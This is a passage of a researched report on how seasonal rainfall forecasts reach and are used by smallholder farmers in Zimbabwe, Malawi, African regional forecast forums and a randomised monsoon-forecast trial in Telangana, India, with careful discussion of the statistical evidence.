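Suppose a farmer had heard the real percentages and began with 50% confidence that the forecaster was any good. The forecast gave near-normal rain a 35% chance, and the historical record gave it a 33% chance. If she judged the season's rain near normal, her confidence should have risen only to 51%. If she judged it below normal, her confidence should have risen to 60%.

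A farmer who had heard an unqualified prediction of drought, and thought the rains were near normal, had good reason to lose much more trust. The following season, forecasters predicted above-average rain for January to March 1999, but southern Africa got less than average, Roger Blench notes in a briefing for the London think tank ODI (1999). By the benchmark used earlier, two errors in a row would lower the farmer's confidence from 50% to 17%.

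Her distrust of the forecasts she received would therefore be justified. If she also distrusts the weather service's actual percentages, that is still underreliance, but she had no way of knowing that the radio had left them out.

Several accounts indicate that trust in the forecasts fell. Patt describes widespread criticism of the weather service, and Blench reports "considerable scepticism". A leader of the smallholders' union blamed the forecasts for "overwhelming panic". IEMA's *El Niño forecasts help farmers* (2005) reports that Patt's team still met a fair degree of scepticism among farmers when it began its work in September 2000. But none of these sources measured trust before the 1997–98 season, so the size of the fall is unknown.

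Blench doubted that probabilities would solve the problem, partly because no sensible farmer would rely entirely on a single forecast. Small farmers spread their risks by mixing crops and varieties, and they adjust as the rain arrives. This is a reason not to tell farmers to follow the most likely category, but a farmer who mixes crops can still use the probabilities to choose the mix.

### Six obstacles to using a forecast

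In 2002 Patt and Chiedza Gwata, a lecturer in agricultural economics at the University of Zimbabwe, identified six constraints that kept subsistence farmers from using forecasts. Patt explains them in his Tudor Rose account:

1. **Credibility:** farmers who remember an apparent error may not believe the next forecast.
2. **Legitimacy:** they may feel that the forecast pushes aside local methods of prediction, or that it serves others, such as the bankers who restricted credit.
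3. **Scale:** a forecast for a whole country does not tell a farmer what to expect in her village.
4. **Understanding:** she may take a probability for a certainty.
5. **Procedures:** a forecast that passes through national, provincial and local meetings can arrive weeks late, after she has bought her seed.
6. **Choice:** the local shop may not stock the right variety, or she may have no draft animals when it is time to plant.

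Only the first and fourth constraints concern what a farmer believes about the forecast or its odds. Patt thought better communication could overcome at least four of the constraints. For example, explaining the odds could improve understanding and protect the forecaster's credibility when the most likely outcome doesn't occur. The forecasters could do little about seed stocks or draft animals.

### Games with a roulette wheel

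Officials who simplified the forecast assumed that farmers could not handle probabilities. Patt tested that assumption with almost 100 subsistence farmers from seven communities, using a modified roulette wheel and small cash prizes.

In one game, half the wheel was red and half was green. A winning bet on red paid 2 Zimbabwe dollars and a winning bet on green paid 3, so green was always the better bet, however cautious the player. Even so, in five rounds at the start of the session, almost everyone bet on red at least once.

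The second game resembled a farming decision. Patt's team divided the wheel into good rains and drought, and players chose a crop:

| Crop | Prize if good rains | Prize if drought |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | 5 | 0 |
| Millet | 3 | 2 |

If the chance of drought is p, maize pays 5 × (1 − p) on average and millet pays 3 − p. These averages are equal when p is 50%, so a player who cares only about the average should choose maize below that and millet above it. A cautious player might reasonably switch to millet at a lower chance of drought, because millet always pays something. Over ten rounds the researchers changed the sizes of the two areas, and the farmers changed their bets in response.

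The farmers then played five more rounds of red and green. This time almost half of them bet on green every time, including close to 60% of the women and just over 30% of the men. Someone betting at random would pick green all five times only about 3% of the time, so luck cannot explain the result. Patt found that the farmers did about as well as people in similar experiments in industrialised countries. Confusion about probability is common, and a little practice seems to reduce it.

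More than half of the players still made some bad bets at the end, and the experiment had no comparison group to show which part of the session helped. The games also left out trust, because players could see how much of the wheel was marked as drought, whereas a farmer has to take the forecaster's word for the odds. Players saw the result within seconds and could try again, while a farmer has to wait a year for the next season.

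The results nevertheless weaken the case for withholding the probabilities. Suarez and Patt, in *Cognition, Caution, and Credibility*, argue from their work in Zimbabwe that people who communicate forecasts tend to overestimate the danger of doing harm, and so tell users too little. The events of 1997–98 suggest that leaving out the uncertainty can also do harm.

### Four villages, five years of workshops

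From 2000 to 2004, Patt, Gwata and Pablo Suarez of Boston University held a workshop every year in four farming communities. They invited about 50 farmers to each one, few enough for everyone to talk. Janet Raloff, in *Science News*, describes them as a randomly chosen cross-section of growers.

The farmers first compared the previous season's forecast with the rain that fell and discussed which varieties had done best. They then described the local signs they were using to predict the coming season. Next, the researchers presented the new probabilistic forecast, which the regional forum had issued only days earlier and Zimbabwe's weather service had adapted to the country. The researchers took questions, compared the forecast with the local signs and used local rainfall records to work out what the odds meant in amounts of rain. Extension agents then discussed which varieties to plant and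 when, and the workshop ended with a meal.

This format dealt with several of the six obstacles. Farmers heard the forecast before they had to choose seed, someone related it to local rainfall, and nobody asked them to give up their own signs. The yearly review also let them discuss a disappointing forecast with the people who had presented it. Farmers said that asking questions made them more confident in the forecast. Many had not realised that it was essentially the same forecast they heard on the radio.

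For the harvests of 2003 and 2004, the researchers surveyed a random sample of households in each community, including people who had not attended the workshops, and got usable answers from 495. *Effects of seasonal climate forecasts and participatory workshops among subsistence farmers* (Patt, Suarez and Gwata, 2005) reports the results, and Patt's Tudor Rose account gives the details.

In two of the communities, the people who came to the workshops were unusually good farmers, so the researchers could not fairly compare them with the rest. In the other two, they found no apparent difference between the groups. Most of the workshop attendees there said they had used the forecast to make a different decision, compared with about 10% of those who had only heard it some other way. Patt puts the difference at a factor of five.

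The researchers measured each farmer's yield against her own estimates of her past yields. A farmer who always exaggerates inflates both figures, so much of the error cancels out. They then compared farmers who said they had changed a decision because of the forecast with farmers who had not.

| Season | Rain | Advantage of farmers who used the forecast | Statistical strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–03 | Below normal | 3.6% | Not significant |
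| 2003–04 | Near normal | 18.7% | Significant at the 90% level |
| Both | | 9.4% | Significant at the 95% level |

If using the forecast made no difference, chance would produce a two-year gap this large less than one time in 20. For 2003–04 alone, the figure is one in ten, which is fairly weak evidence. The 2002–03 gap could easily be due to chance.

The forecast may have helped more in the better year because a good outlook lets a farmer who usually protects herself against drought plant something that yields more. In a bad year, most farmers harvested close to their lowest yields whatever they did. The regional outlook for 2003–04, archived by the farm-weather service WAMIS (2023), was for normal or better early rains in most of the region, except for some drier areas that did not include Zimbabwe. This explanation fits the pattern, but with only two seasons to compare, the pattern may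 be due to chance.

### Did the forecast raise harvests?

The researchers controlled whom they invited, but farmers decided for themselves whether to use the forecast. Those who used it may have differed in ways that would have given them better harvests anyway. Comparing each farmer's harvest with her own past harvests accounts for advantages she has every year, but not for advantages that were new that season. For example, a household that had just acquired an ox or some cash could more easily change its plans, and would probably harvest more even without a forecast.

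Another weakness of the survey is that farmers reported both their decisions and their yields after the growing season. A farmer who had just had a good harvest might be more inclined to remember following the forecast. The workshops also included advice on varieties and planting dates, which could have raised yields whatever the forecast was.

A stronger test would compare the harvests of everyone invited with those of everyone not invited, whether or not they used the forecast, because random invitation makes the two groups alike on average. But if invitations raised use from 10% to 50%, and using the forecast really raised harvests by 9.4%, the invited group's harvests would be only about 3.8% larger. A comparison of a few hundred households with widely varying harvests could easily miss a difference that small.

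In Patt's account, the 9.4% gain compares the harvests of farmers who used the forecast with those of farmers who did not. A news release carried by NASA Earth Observatory instead described the gain as relative to the harvests of farmers who had not attended the workshops.

The evidence that workshops increased use is better. Small differences between the groups can't easily explain the gap between about 10% and a majority, although the clean comparison comes from only two communities. Some people may also have said they used the forecast to please the researchers who had hosted them. Even so, the study shows that many subsistence farmers will act on a probabilistic forecast when someone explains it in time. The harvest results suggest they may have gained by doing so, and give no sign that they were worse off on average.

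Neither season brought another apparent forecast failure. The regional outlook for January to March 2003, posted on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian news site, listed normal rain as likely but noted that rainfall in Zimbabwe could be below normal, and it was. The next season's rains were close to normal, again roughly in line with the outlook. The yearly reviews might have helped farmers keep a sense of proportion after a season like 1997–98, but the harvest data cannot show whether they would have.

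Most farmers never attended such a workshop. Grey (2019), in *Accessing seasonal weather forecasts and drought prediction information for rural households*, surveyed 217 households in Zimbabwe's Chirumhanzu district. Most had access to seasonal forecasts, and almost half of the respondents got them by radio. Some found the forecasts unreliable or hard to understand and turned to traditional signs instead.

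## Extension agents and regional forecast meetings in Africa

The forecast a Zimbabwean farmer hears on the radio or from an extension agent starts at a regional climate outlook forum, like the one in Kadoma in 1997. It usually passes through a national weather service and a ministry before reaching the broadcaster or agent. These intermediaries can add local detail that a regional map lacks, such as what the odds mean for her village and which seed would suit them, but they often leave out the odds themselves.

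### From the forum to the farm

The southern African forum met in Swakopmund, Namibia, from 25 to 28 August 2026. The statement SADC published afterwards divides the season into four overlapping three-month periods and puts each area into one of four categories. Southern Zimbabwe, where the maize farmer of the first section lives, is in the "below-normal" category for October to December and the milder "normal to below-normal" category for January to March. But the statement's opening summary lists all of Zimbabwe under below-normal rainfall for January to March, so the forecast loses some local detail before it leaves the forum.

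The percentages disappear at the same point. According to *Status of implementation of OSF at SADC CSC and SARCOF* (2024), a report to SADC by the consultants AtkinsRéalis, each category stands for fixed chances. "Below-normal" means a 40% chance of a dry season, 35% of a near-normal one and 25% of a wet one. "Normal to below-normal" means 35%, 40% and 25%, and the two wetter categories mirror these. In 2024 the forum printed the chances in a corner of its maps, but the text of the 2026 statement leaves them out. If the scale hasn't changed, the farmer faces a 40% chance of a dry October to December, which is her threshold for buying drought-tolerant seed. A dry season would then be less likely than not, despite the "high confidence" rating.

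A fixed scale also limits who can use the forecast. The stated chance of a dry season is now always 25%, 35% or 40%, although in 1997 the forum could still give a 50% chance. The forecast can therefore only change the decisions of people whose thresholds lie between 25% and 40%. The farmer's neighbour, who needs a 67% chance before acting, would never have reason to act on it, however strong the El Niño.

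As in 1997, the forum refers users to their national weather services. Many countries then hold their own forum to produce a more detailed national outlook, as WMO's *Regional Climate Outlook Forums and Regional Climate Forums* explains. This takes up some of the weeks before planting. Meanwhile, the regional forecast circulates without this national detail. On 31 August, CCARDESA (2026), a body that coordinates agricultural research in southern Africa, issued a call for early action that began with the forecast of below-normal rain across large parts of the region. In September, Zimbabwe's ministers issued their own advice to prepare, without giving the probabilities.

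An extension agent reaches fewer people than the radio but knows the local soils and shops, and can answer questions. However, the forecast may reach the agent only as a category and some official advice. *Factors Undermining the Use of Seasonal Climate Forecasts Among Farmers* (Ebhuoma, 2022) reviewed 17 studies from South Africa and Zimbabwe. Among the main obstacles were forecasts that arrived at the wrong time and farmers' difficulty in interpreting probabilities.

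### How a forum reaches agreement

*Skill of dynamical and GHACOF consensus seasonal forecasts of East African rainfall* (Walker, Birch and colleagues, 2019) describes how eastern Africa produced its seasonal forecasts for two decades. Forecasters from each country used climate models, statistical forecasts and their own knowledge of the local climate to divide their country into zones and assign rainfall probabilities to each. The regional climate centre, ICPAC, then combined the national maps. Where zones didn't match at a border, forecasters from the two countries defended their choices until they agreed.

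AtkinsRéalis found that in southern Africa the final session used to be a loosely structured discussion, often swayed by power dynamics among the participants. Forecasters settled many border disputes by citing the state of El Niño, without checking the statistical results on which their forecasts were supposedly based. Those results were also flawed, because the forum's software ignored any weather station where its statistical model showed no skill, so a zone's forecast sometimes depended on one station out of 20. The forum also had no category for "no signal", so it had to announce a tilt towards wet or dry even when the evidence supported neither.

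### Too much weight on "near normal"

Walker and colleagues compared the East African forum's forecasts from 1998 to 2015 with the rain that fell, using a grid of squares about 280 km wide. They treated the most likely category as the forecast. The forum gave near-normal rainfall the highest chance 81% of the time for the March to May rains and 71% of the time for the October to December rains. In both seasons, those forecasts were right 34% of the time, about as often as a guess would be.

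The table compares the forum with a Met Office climate model for October to December. The last three rows come from the study's counts.

| | Forum | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts with near normal most likely | 71% | 38% |
| Near-normal forecasts that were right | 34% | 40% |
| Dry outcomes that had been forecast as dry | 19% | 42% |
| Dry forecasts that were right | 63% | 44% |
| Forecast of one extreme, outcome at the other | 3% | 14% |

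The forum seldom forecast dry conditions, but it was right in 63% of the 90 cases when it did. Its forecasters apparently knew more than they were willing to announce. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the sample is small and neighbouring squares tend to be dry in the same years, so the forecasts are not independent tests.

Giving near-normal rainfall a high probability is a strong claim, even though it sounds modest. Forecasters often started with a 40% chance for near normal and then divided the rest between above and below normal. If rainfall follows a bell curve, a 40% chance for the middle third, with the rest split evenly, implies a range of likely outcomes nearly a fifth narrower than the historical one. Forecasters had little basis for such a claim about the March to May rains, for which even the Met Office model had almost no skill. Southern Africa's fixed scale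 has the same bias, because it always gives near normal at least a 35% chance, slightly more than the usual one third.

An earlier review by Mason and Chidzambwa, which Walker and colleagues cite, found this bias toward near-normal forecasts in the forums of eastern, western and southern Africa. Fear of blame would explain it. Suppose forecasters privately expect a 50% chance of a dry season, a 30% chance of a near-normal one and a 20% chance of a wet one. If they announce "dry", they will be right half the time, but one year in five will be wet and farmers who prepared for drought will blame them. If they announce "near normal", they will be right only 30% of the time but never wrong by more than one category.

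The southern African forum's method of scoring its own forecasts rewarded this caution. It counted a forecast as a complete miss only if the forecast was for one extreme and the other occurred, so "normal to below-normal" could never be a complete miss. An evaluation of the West African forum's forecasts from 1998 to 2023 also attributed the excess of near-normal forecasts to the experts' aversion to risk.

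This hedging protects forecasters but harms farmers who could have prepared. It would do less harm to a farmer who saw the full percentages, because a forecast of 35% dry, 40% near normal and 25% wet still shows that dry is more likely than wet. But the East African forum also adjusted its percentages too little. When it gave a wet or dry season a higher chance than usual, that outcome occurred even more often than forecast.

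### What more objective methods have changed

Forecasters call a seasonal forecast objective if it is based mainly on climate models and follows a documented procedure that others could repeat. Eastern Africa switched to objective forecasts in 2019, according to FARM-D's *A new seasonal climate forecast system supports East African agriculture*. By 2024 ICPAC was combining the output of nine global forecasting centres and correcting it with three statistical techniques, according to its *GHACOF67 Technical Statement* (2024).

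Its forecasts can now be much bolder, such as the 90% chance of above-normal rain in one zone for October to December 2026. However, models tend to be overconfident, whereas committees tend to be too cautious. Walker and colleagues found that the Met Office model was generally overconfident about these rains, but highly reliable in years when it forecast a marked temperature difference between the two sides of the Indian Ocean. Forecasters expected a strong difference in late 2026, which gives the 90% forecast some support, though a single season cannot confirm it.

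West Africa's regional centre, AGRHYMET, has built an objective seasonal forecasting system that includes AI algorithms. *Comparative performance of the objective vs. consensual seasonal climate forecasting approaches* (Tanimoune, Nimon and colleagues, 2025) reports the centre's own assessment, in which the system was 66% accurate on average, compared with 46% for the consensus method. For below-normal rain the figures were 53% and 21%, and for above-normal rain 94% and 71%. A system can catch nearly every wet season by forecasting wet seasons too often, so the 94% is hard to judge without a count of false alarms. The directors of 17 national weather services have endorsed the change to the objective system.

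Forecasting methods have improved, but forecast summaries do not necessarily open with probabilities. The summary of AGRHYMET's *2026 Regional Climate Outlook Forum of Seasonal Forecasts of Agro-hydro-climatic Characteristics* (2026) begins by forecasting "above-average to average" rainfall for the central and eastern Sahel. It also covers the start and end of the rains and the length of dry spells, which many farmers need more than a seasonal total.

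Southern Africa has changed less. AtkinsRéalis found that national forecasters and SADC staff were unwilling to give up the consensus method, so it tried to improve the method with written records of each country's choices, a draft map to start the discussion and confidence ratings. The 2026 statement still lists expert interpretation among the forum's methods.

### PICSA: starting with the farm

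Even a perfectly calibrated regional forecast does not tell a farmer what to plant. Participatory Integrated Climate Services for Agriculture, or PICSA, is a training method from the University of Reading that starts with the farm and brings in the seasonal forecast late. Abidoye, Aladysheva and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting farmers dealing with climate change*, report that more than 20 countries have used it. Extension agents learn the method and then lead groups of farmers through 12 steps, ideally starting at least eight to 12 weeks before the rains. The main ones are:

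1. Each farmer sets out what she has and what she already does, including her crops, livestock and other work.
2. The group studies graphs of past local rainfall and works out how often a season would have suited a particular crop.
3. She picks out the crops, livestock or other activities that might suit her.
4. She draws up a budget for each option, with its costs and likely returns.
5. When the seasonal forecast arrives, she checks whether it changes her plan.

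In a hypothetical example of these steps, a farmer considers a long-season maize variety that needs 500 mm of rain. The graph shows that 18 of the last 30 seasons had that much: all ten of the wettest, eight of the middle ten and none of the driest ten. The chance of enough rain is therefore 60%. By her budget, this maize earns 60 if the rain is sufficient and loses 20 if it isn't, while a short-season variety earns 25 either way. The long-season maize earns 28 on average, so she plans to plant it.

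Then the forecast gives a 40% chance of a dry season, 35% of a near-normal one and 25% of a wet one. If those odds hold for her village, the chance of 500 mm falls to 0.35 × 80% + 0.25 × 100%, or 53%. The long-season maize now averages 22.4, so she does better to switch to the short-season variety. Most of what she knows about her odds comes from the local record, and the forecast lowers the chance of 500 mm by only seven points. She can also see how close the decision was, which an instruction to plant the short-season variety would have hidden.

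### What the evaluations found

Most of the evidence on PICSA comes from trained farmers' own reports. Across several countries, 52% to 99% of them said they had changed their crops, livestock or other work because of the training. PICSA's developers produced some of the evaluations, and also co-wrote Clarkson, Dorward and colleagues' *Participatory Integrated Climate Services for Agriculture (PICSA)*, which evaluates the method's use in Rwanda in 2017–18. Farmers make changes every year anyway (in Malawi, 32% of untrained farmers had changed something about their crops), so a raw count of changes overstates PICSA's effect.

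Abidoye and colleagues made the first comparison designed to deal with this problem, though it was not randomised. In October 2020 they surveyed 154 households in four districts of Malawi where a lead farmer (one chosen to pass on advice to others) had attended PICSA training, and 214 lead-farmer households in four districts that PICSA had not yet reached. They matched or weighted the two groups on characteristics such as housing, past rainfall and how many technologies the lead farmer promoted, and dropped households without a good match, which left about 310. The ranges below come from three statistical methods.

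| Outcome, 2019–20 season | Untrained group | Estimated effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Used a seasonal forecast to plan farm decisions | 2% | +7 to 8 points |
| Used a seasonal forecast to choose a crop variety | 18% | +18 to 22 points |
| Changed crop activities | 32% | +22 to 36 points |
| Maize yield (kg per hectare) | 1,979 | +824 to 1,176 |

Households in the trained group also reported less food insecurity. The first two rows both suggest more use of forecasts, but they are hard to reconcile because choosing a variety is itself a farm decision.

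The forecast cannot explain the rise in yields. If it did, each additional household that planned with a forecast would have had to gain more than 10,000 kg per hectare, in a country where smallholders usually harvest between 1,400 and 2,400. Even if the whole gain came from the extra forecast users in the second row, each would have had to gain about 4,000 kg per hectare. Most of the rise must have come from other parts of the training or from existing differences between the groups.

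The researchers had no yields from before the training for these households, although a national survey had found no significant difference in maize yields between the two sets of districts. Extension agents had also chosen the lead farmers partly for their motivation. The yield estimates are also imprecise. The smallest has a 95% confidence interval of about 130 to 1,510 kg. A gain of 13%, the average that a review found for farmer field schools, would be about 260 kg, which is within that interval.

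The Malawi study is therefore decent evidence that the training led more lead farmers to use forecasts, but weak evidence about how much more they harvested. The evidence from the Zimbabwean workshops of 2000 to 2004 is much the same.

### What agents and seed sellers stand to gain

Extension agents have little reason to pass on a forecast's probabilities. Farmers want to know what to plant, and it takes a minute to tell a hundred people to plant the short-season variety. Explaining a 40% chance and helping each farmer weigh it against her own costs takes an afternoon with a small group. In 1997, Zimbabwe's agents also thought they were sparing farmers confusion. But an instruction, like Ceará's seed programme, sets the same threshold for acting for everyone, and if the drought doesn't come, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or the precaution was unneeded. ODI warned in 1999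 that simplifying forecasts for extension services might create more confusion than it removed.

Seed suppliers have to commit earlier than farmers. Companies grow seed at least a season before they sell it, so after a forum in late August they can move stock between districts but cannot produce more for October. A shopkeeper who orders before the forum has to guess what the forecast will be and whether her customers will act on it. The rain comes too late to affect her sales. ODI noted that a drought forecast was unlikely to bring more suitable seed into the shops.

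A large buyer can sometimes fill the gap. Walker and colleagues report that in 2009 the Kenya Red Cross distributed extra seed across the country based on the forum's forecast, and a bumper harvest followed. This is a success that people remembered afterwards, so it does not show how often acting on a forecast this way succeeds.

### Who the agents miss

In Malawi, the PICSA project favoured areas close to weather stations, because its method needs local rainfall records. It then chose places with an extension agent in post who seemed motivated. These criteria narrowed the project's reach, leaving out remote households that had neither. In August 2018, experts trained 92 agents, who each taught an average of two groups of 25 to 40 lead farmers, or roughly 4,600 to 7,400 people in total.

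Lead farmers tend to be wealthier and better connected than their neighbours. The project had planned to train ordinary farmers too, but instead asked lead farmers to share what they had learned. They reported sharing it with an average of 17 people outside their households. Nobody in the study checked what those people understood, and Abidoye and colleagues call it ambitious to assume that lead farmers would pass the content on. If each person in a chain had an 80% chance of keeping the odds in the message, the message would still include them after four retellings only 41% of the time.

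The survey also counted households, so it cannot show whether women heard the forecast when their husbands went to the training. In Patt's roulette games, women learned to choose the better bet more often than men did. A programme that reaches only husbands may therefore miss the household members who would make better use of a forecast's probabilities.

### Trusted agents or direct messages

A text message or recorded call can give everyone the same percentages on the same day, without an intermediary turning them into an instruction. It can also reach far more people, as suggested by the 38 million farmers in India's AI forecast programme and the voice calls in the Indian state of Odisha, both described later. But an agent can ask what a farmer's seed costs and check whether she took 40% for a certainty, which isn't possible with a message alone. Some agents now take such questions to chatbots.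 The University of Reading reported that PICSA's reach kept growing in 2025, so agents remain part of the plan in many countries.

The case for agents is strongest for the parts of PICSA that come before the forecast. Rainfall records and a household's costs change slowly, so an agent could work through them with a group once and revisit them every few years. A direct message could then give farmers the new odds each season, unaltered, and they would already know how to use them.

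Malawi's project had planned something similar, with PICSA training alongside forecasts by text message. But by October 2020, only about 14% of the lead farmers in the PICSA districts said they received forecasts or farming advice by text from any source, because the organisation responsible had not yet connected most of their phones. Most of these farmers still heard the forecast from their extension agent, who had received it by text.

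## Telangana, India: a randomised trial of an accurate monsoon forecast

The studies of forecast use in Zimbabwe and Malawi compared groups of farmers who may have differed in other ways. In 2022, a team of economists reduced this problem in Telangana by randomly choosing which villages would get a long-range forecast of the monsoon's arrival. They asked farmers when they expected the rain, both before and after hearing the forecast. *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) gives the latest results. The paper's title and several estimates changed between drafts, and newspapers have since cited one of the older figures as evidence of what AI can do for farmers.

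### Who took part

About 80% of Telangana's rain falls during the monsoon, which arrives in early to mid June on average but can come weeks earlier or later. A late start shortens the growing season. Burlig and colleagues estimate from district records across India that a three-week delay lowers rice yields by 2 to 3.4% and cotton yields by 5.2 to 8.6%. A farmer who expects early rain therefore has good reason to plant more land, and more cotton in particular.

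Most farmers in the study got their information about the coming season from other farmers. Fewer than 10% got it from the government or extension services.

The trial covered 1,240 households in 250 villages in two districts, Medak and Mahabubnagar. The researchers left out heavily irrigated villages, where the date of the rains matters less. They offered the forecast to households in 100 villages and offered nothing in another 100, the control group. In the remaining 50, they offered insurance that paid up to about $190 if the monsoon came late. Insurance reduces a farmer's potential losses without giving her any information about the weather, so including it helps separate the effect of lower risk from the effect of the forecast's information.

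### The forecast and its record

Scientists at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, in Germany, developed the forecast and published the method in 2016. It uses temperature and humidity in the months before the monsoon to predict when the rains will reach a particular region. The forecast comes out about 40 days ahead, early enough for farmers to change how much land they prepare and which crops they plant. India's official onset forecast gives only two weeks' notice and covers only the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, at the country's southern tip. The arrival date there is almost unrelated to the date elsewhere.

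For the years 1965 to 2015, the Potsdam method put the monsoon's onset within a week of the true date 73% of the time. Burlig and colleagues report that the standard deviation of the onset date is about 20 days in Telangana and about a week and a half in a typical Indian district. If onset dates follow a bell curve, someone who named the average date every year would be within a week 27% of the time in Telangana and 50% of the time in a typical district. The forecast is more accurate than either, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. Most of its record also comes from running the method on past years, which can overstate accuracy because the designers already knew the outcomes.

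The researchers told farmers that the forecast had been within a week in 37 of the past 50 years, including all of the past ten. They gave farmers a sheet showing whether it had been right each year. A forecast that is right 73% of the time would be right ten times in a row only about 4% of the time, so either the forecast had improved or the ten-year run was luck. A farmer who looked only at the last ten years could easily expect too much of the forecast.

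In 2022, farmers received a forecast that the monsoon was likely to start between 11 and 19 June, that a dry spell was likely from 20 to 29 June, and that continuous rain would follow. The Potsdam model produces a probability for each possible date, but farmers heard only the likely range. To judge how far to rely on the forecast, they had to combine the dates with its track record themselves.

Burlig and colleagues worked with ICRISAT, an international crop research institute, partly so that farmers would find the forecast credible. ICRISAT has its headquarters near the study villages and has worked in the area for over 50 years. Every forecast village got the forecast from ICRISAT, so the trial cannot show how much less farmers would have believed it from an unfamiliar organisation.

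Before getting the forecast, each farmer named the most they would pay for it, then opened an envelope containing the actual price, which was zero for 95% of households. About 88% of households ended up with the forecast. Farmers were willing to pay an average of $1.08 for it, compared with $1.29 for the insurance. They may have valued the forecast more than they were willing to pay, since they may have expected to hear it from a neighbour for free.

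### Ten beans

An interviewer asked each farmer to show when she expected the monsoon to arrive by placing ten beans along a row of kartes, the roughly two-week periods into which farmers in the area divide the year. The farmer first laid out the beans to show when the monsoon had arrived over the past ten years. The interviewer then asked whether she expected this year's monsoon to be early, late or on time, and she moved the beans to match. If she left six beans on one karte, she believed there was a 60% chance that the monsoon would arrive in that period.

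Some farmers expected the monsoon to arrive up to four weeks earlier than others did, and nearly half of the variation in expectations was between farmers in the same village. In the control group, farmers who expected a later monsoon planted less land, were less likely to grow a cash crop such as cotton and spent less on inputs.

### Good news for one farmer, bad news for another

The forecast was for an average monsoon, with rain arriving around mid-June. This was bad news for a farmer who expected rain in late May, because her season would be shorter than she had thought and she should plant less. It was good news for a farmer who expected rain in July, who should plant more. A farmer who already expected rain in mid-June had no reason to change her plans.

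Burlig and colleagues therefore split farmers into thirds by their prior beliefs and compared each third with control farmers who had held similar beliefs. They had planned to use two groups, but about 40% of farmers already expected the monsoon within the forecast period. An analysis without grouping gave similar results.

| Effect of offering the forecast | Had expected early rain | Had expected average timing | Had expected late rain |
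|---|---|---|---|
| Land cultivated | −22% | −3% | +21% |
| Grew a cash crop (points) | +1.5 | +4.5 | +17.1 |
| Added a crop since last year (points) | −11.3 | +1.1 | +13.5 |
| Spending on inputs | −9% | −4% | +31% |
| Investment index (standard deviations) | −0.08 | +0.03 | +0.31 |
| Owned a non-farm business (points) | +6 | +1 | −5 |

The investment index combines land, cash crops and spending. It rose by 0.31 standard deviations among farmers who got good news, enough to move a farmer from the middle of the group to about the 62nd percentile if the index follows a bell curve. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.49, so these farmers clearly invested more. The fall of 0.08 among farmers who got bad news is much less certain, with an interval from about −0.22 to +0.06. They clearly cultivated less land, but they spent more per acre, so their total spending may not have fallen.

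The business results went in the opposite direction to the farming results, as would happen if farmers were moving effort between the two. But only 14% of households owned such a business, and neither change is statistically significant by itself.

Many farmers responded to the forecast, but some invested more and others less, so the changes largely cancelled out in the average. Across all farmers, the forecast raised the investment index by only 0.04 standard deviations, which chance could easily produce. Researchers who looked only at this average might have concluded that farmers ignored the forecast.

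Insurance did not change farmers' beliefs, but insured farmers who expected early rain planted more, raising their investment by 0.24 standard deviations. Farmers with the same mistaken belief who received the forecast instead planted less.

### The flood, profits and welfare

Heavy flooding hit Telangana in July 2022, and more than half of the farmers reported losing crops to floods or storms. Farmers who had planted more had more crops at risk. Among those who got good news, the estimated effect on farm profit was a loss of $65, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could have been a gain or loss of several hundred dollars.

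Burlig and colleagues also looked separately at the 46% of farmers who reported no such losses. Among them, those with good news produced 57% more than similar control farmers. Their profits rose by an estimated $498, though that increase could be due to chance. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and it selects farmers by losses that may have depended on what they planted, so it is suggestive at best.

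Welfare rose by 0.06 standard deviations on an index of consumption, assets, livestock and savings, enough to move a household from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. The result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). Food consumption showed the clearest gain, rising by 7%, or 87 cents per person a month, but this is no longer significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

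The gain was largest, at 0.14 standard deviations, among farmers who got bad news. This is puzzling because their farm profits fell by an estimated $401 and their earnings from other people's farms and other labour fell by $114, while their business profits rose by only $80. Much of the gain comes from higher estimated savings and assets, which the income figures do not explain. All of these amounts are uncertain, so the discrepancy may be noise, but it is still a reason to trust the results on planting more than the results on welfare.

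### Was a quarter of the way too little?

In early June, about a month after the first interviews, the researchers repeated the bean exercise. The average control farmer's expected onset date was about ten days from the actual one. In the forecast villages the gap was about seven days, or 26% smaller (95% interval 2% to 49%).

Much of the forecast's effect was to keep farmers from moving away from a date that many of them already expected, rather than to move them a quarter of the way towards it. In early May, the average expected date in both groups was close to the forecast. By June, it had moved about ten days later in the control group, perhaps because of something farmers had heard or seen in the meantime, but only about seven days later in the forecast group. Individual beliefs also changed less in the forecast villages than in the control villages.

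Burlig and colleagues describe the shift as consistent with Bayesian updating, because beliefs ended up between the forecast and what farmers would otherwise have thought. But that would be true of any weight between zero and 100%. The size of the right weight depends on how uncertain each source is:

weight on the forecast = (own uncertainty)² / ((own uncertainty)² + (forecast error)²)

The spread of a typical farmer's beans implies a standard deviation of about 13 days. A forecast that falls within a week of the truth 73% of the time has a typical error of about 6.3 days, assuming a bell curve. A farmer who took the stated record at face value should therefore have given the forecast a weight of 169 / (169 + 40), or about 81%. A weight of 26% would be right if the forecast's typical error were 22 days, which would put it within a week of the truth only a quarter of the time. Even the top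 of the confidence interval for the 26% estimate is far below 81%.

This looks like underreliance, but farmers could have had good reasons for a smaller shift:

- **Doubts about the record.** Suppose a farmer thought there was a one-in-three chance that the claimed accuracy was real, and otherwise the forecast was worthless. She should then close about 27% of the gap. Since she was hearing of this forecast for the first time, such caution would be understandable.
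- **Better information of her own.** By June she might have known more than her beans showed in May. To justify a weight of 26%, though, she would have needed to know the date to within about four days. The control farmers were off by about ten, so this can explain only part of the shortfall.
- **A different idea of "arrival".** The forecast put the first rains in one karte and the continuous rains in the next. A farmer who believed every word of it, but counted only continuous rain as the monsoon, would have placed her beans in the later karte. The researchers would then have recorded her as two weeks away from the forecast.

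The definition of onset made a difference in the trial itself. All 25 of the researchers' rain gauges recorded rain in the forecast window, but 13 of them still triggered insurance payouts for a late monsoon, under a deliberately generous rule that did not count early rain if a long dry spell followed.

The bean exercise is also imprecise. A farmer may place ten beans slightly differently on two visits without having changed her mind, so the measured gap can stay above zero even if she fully accepts the forecast. About 12% of households in the forecast villages never received the forecast, and among those that did, the gap shrank by about 29%.

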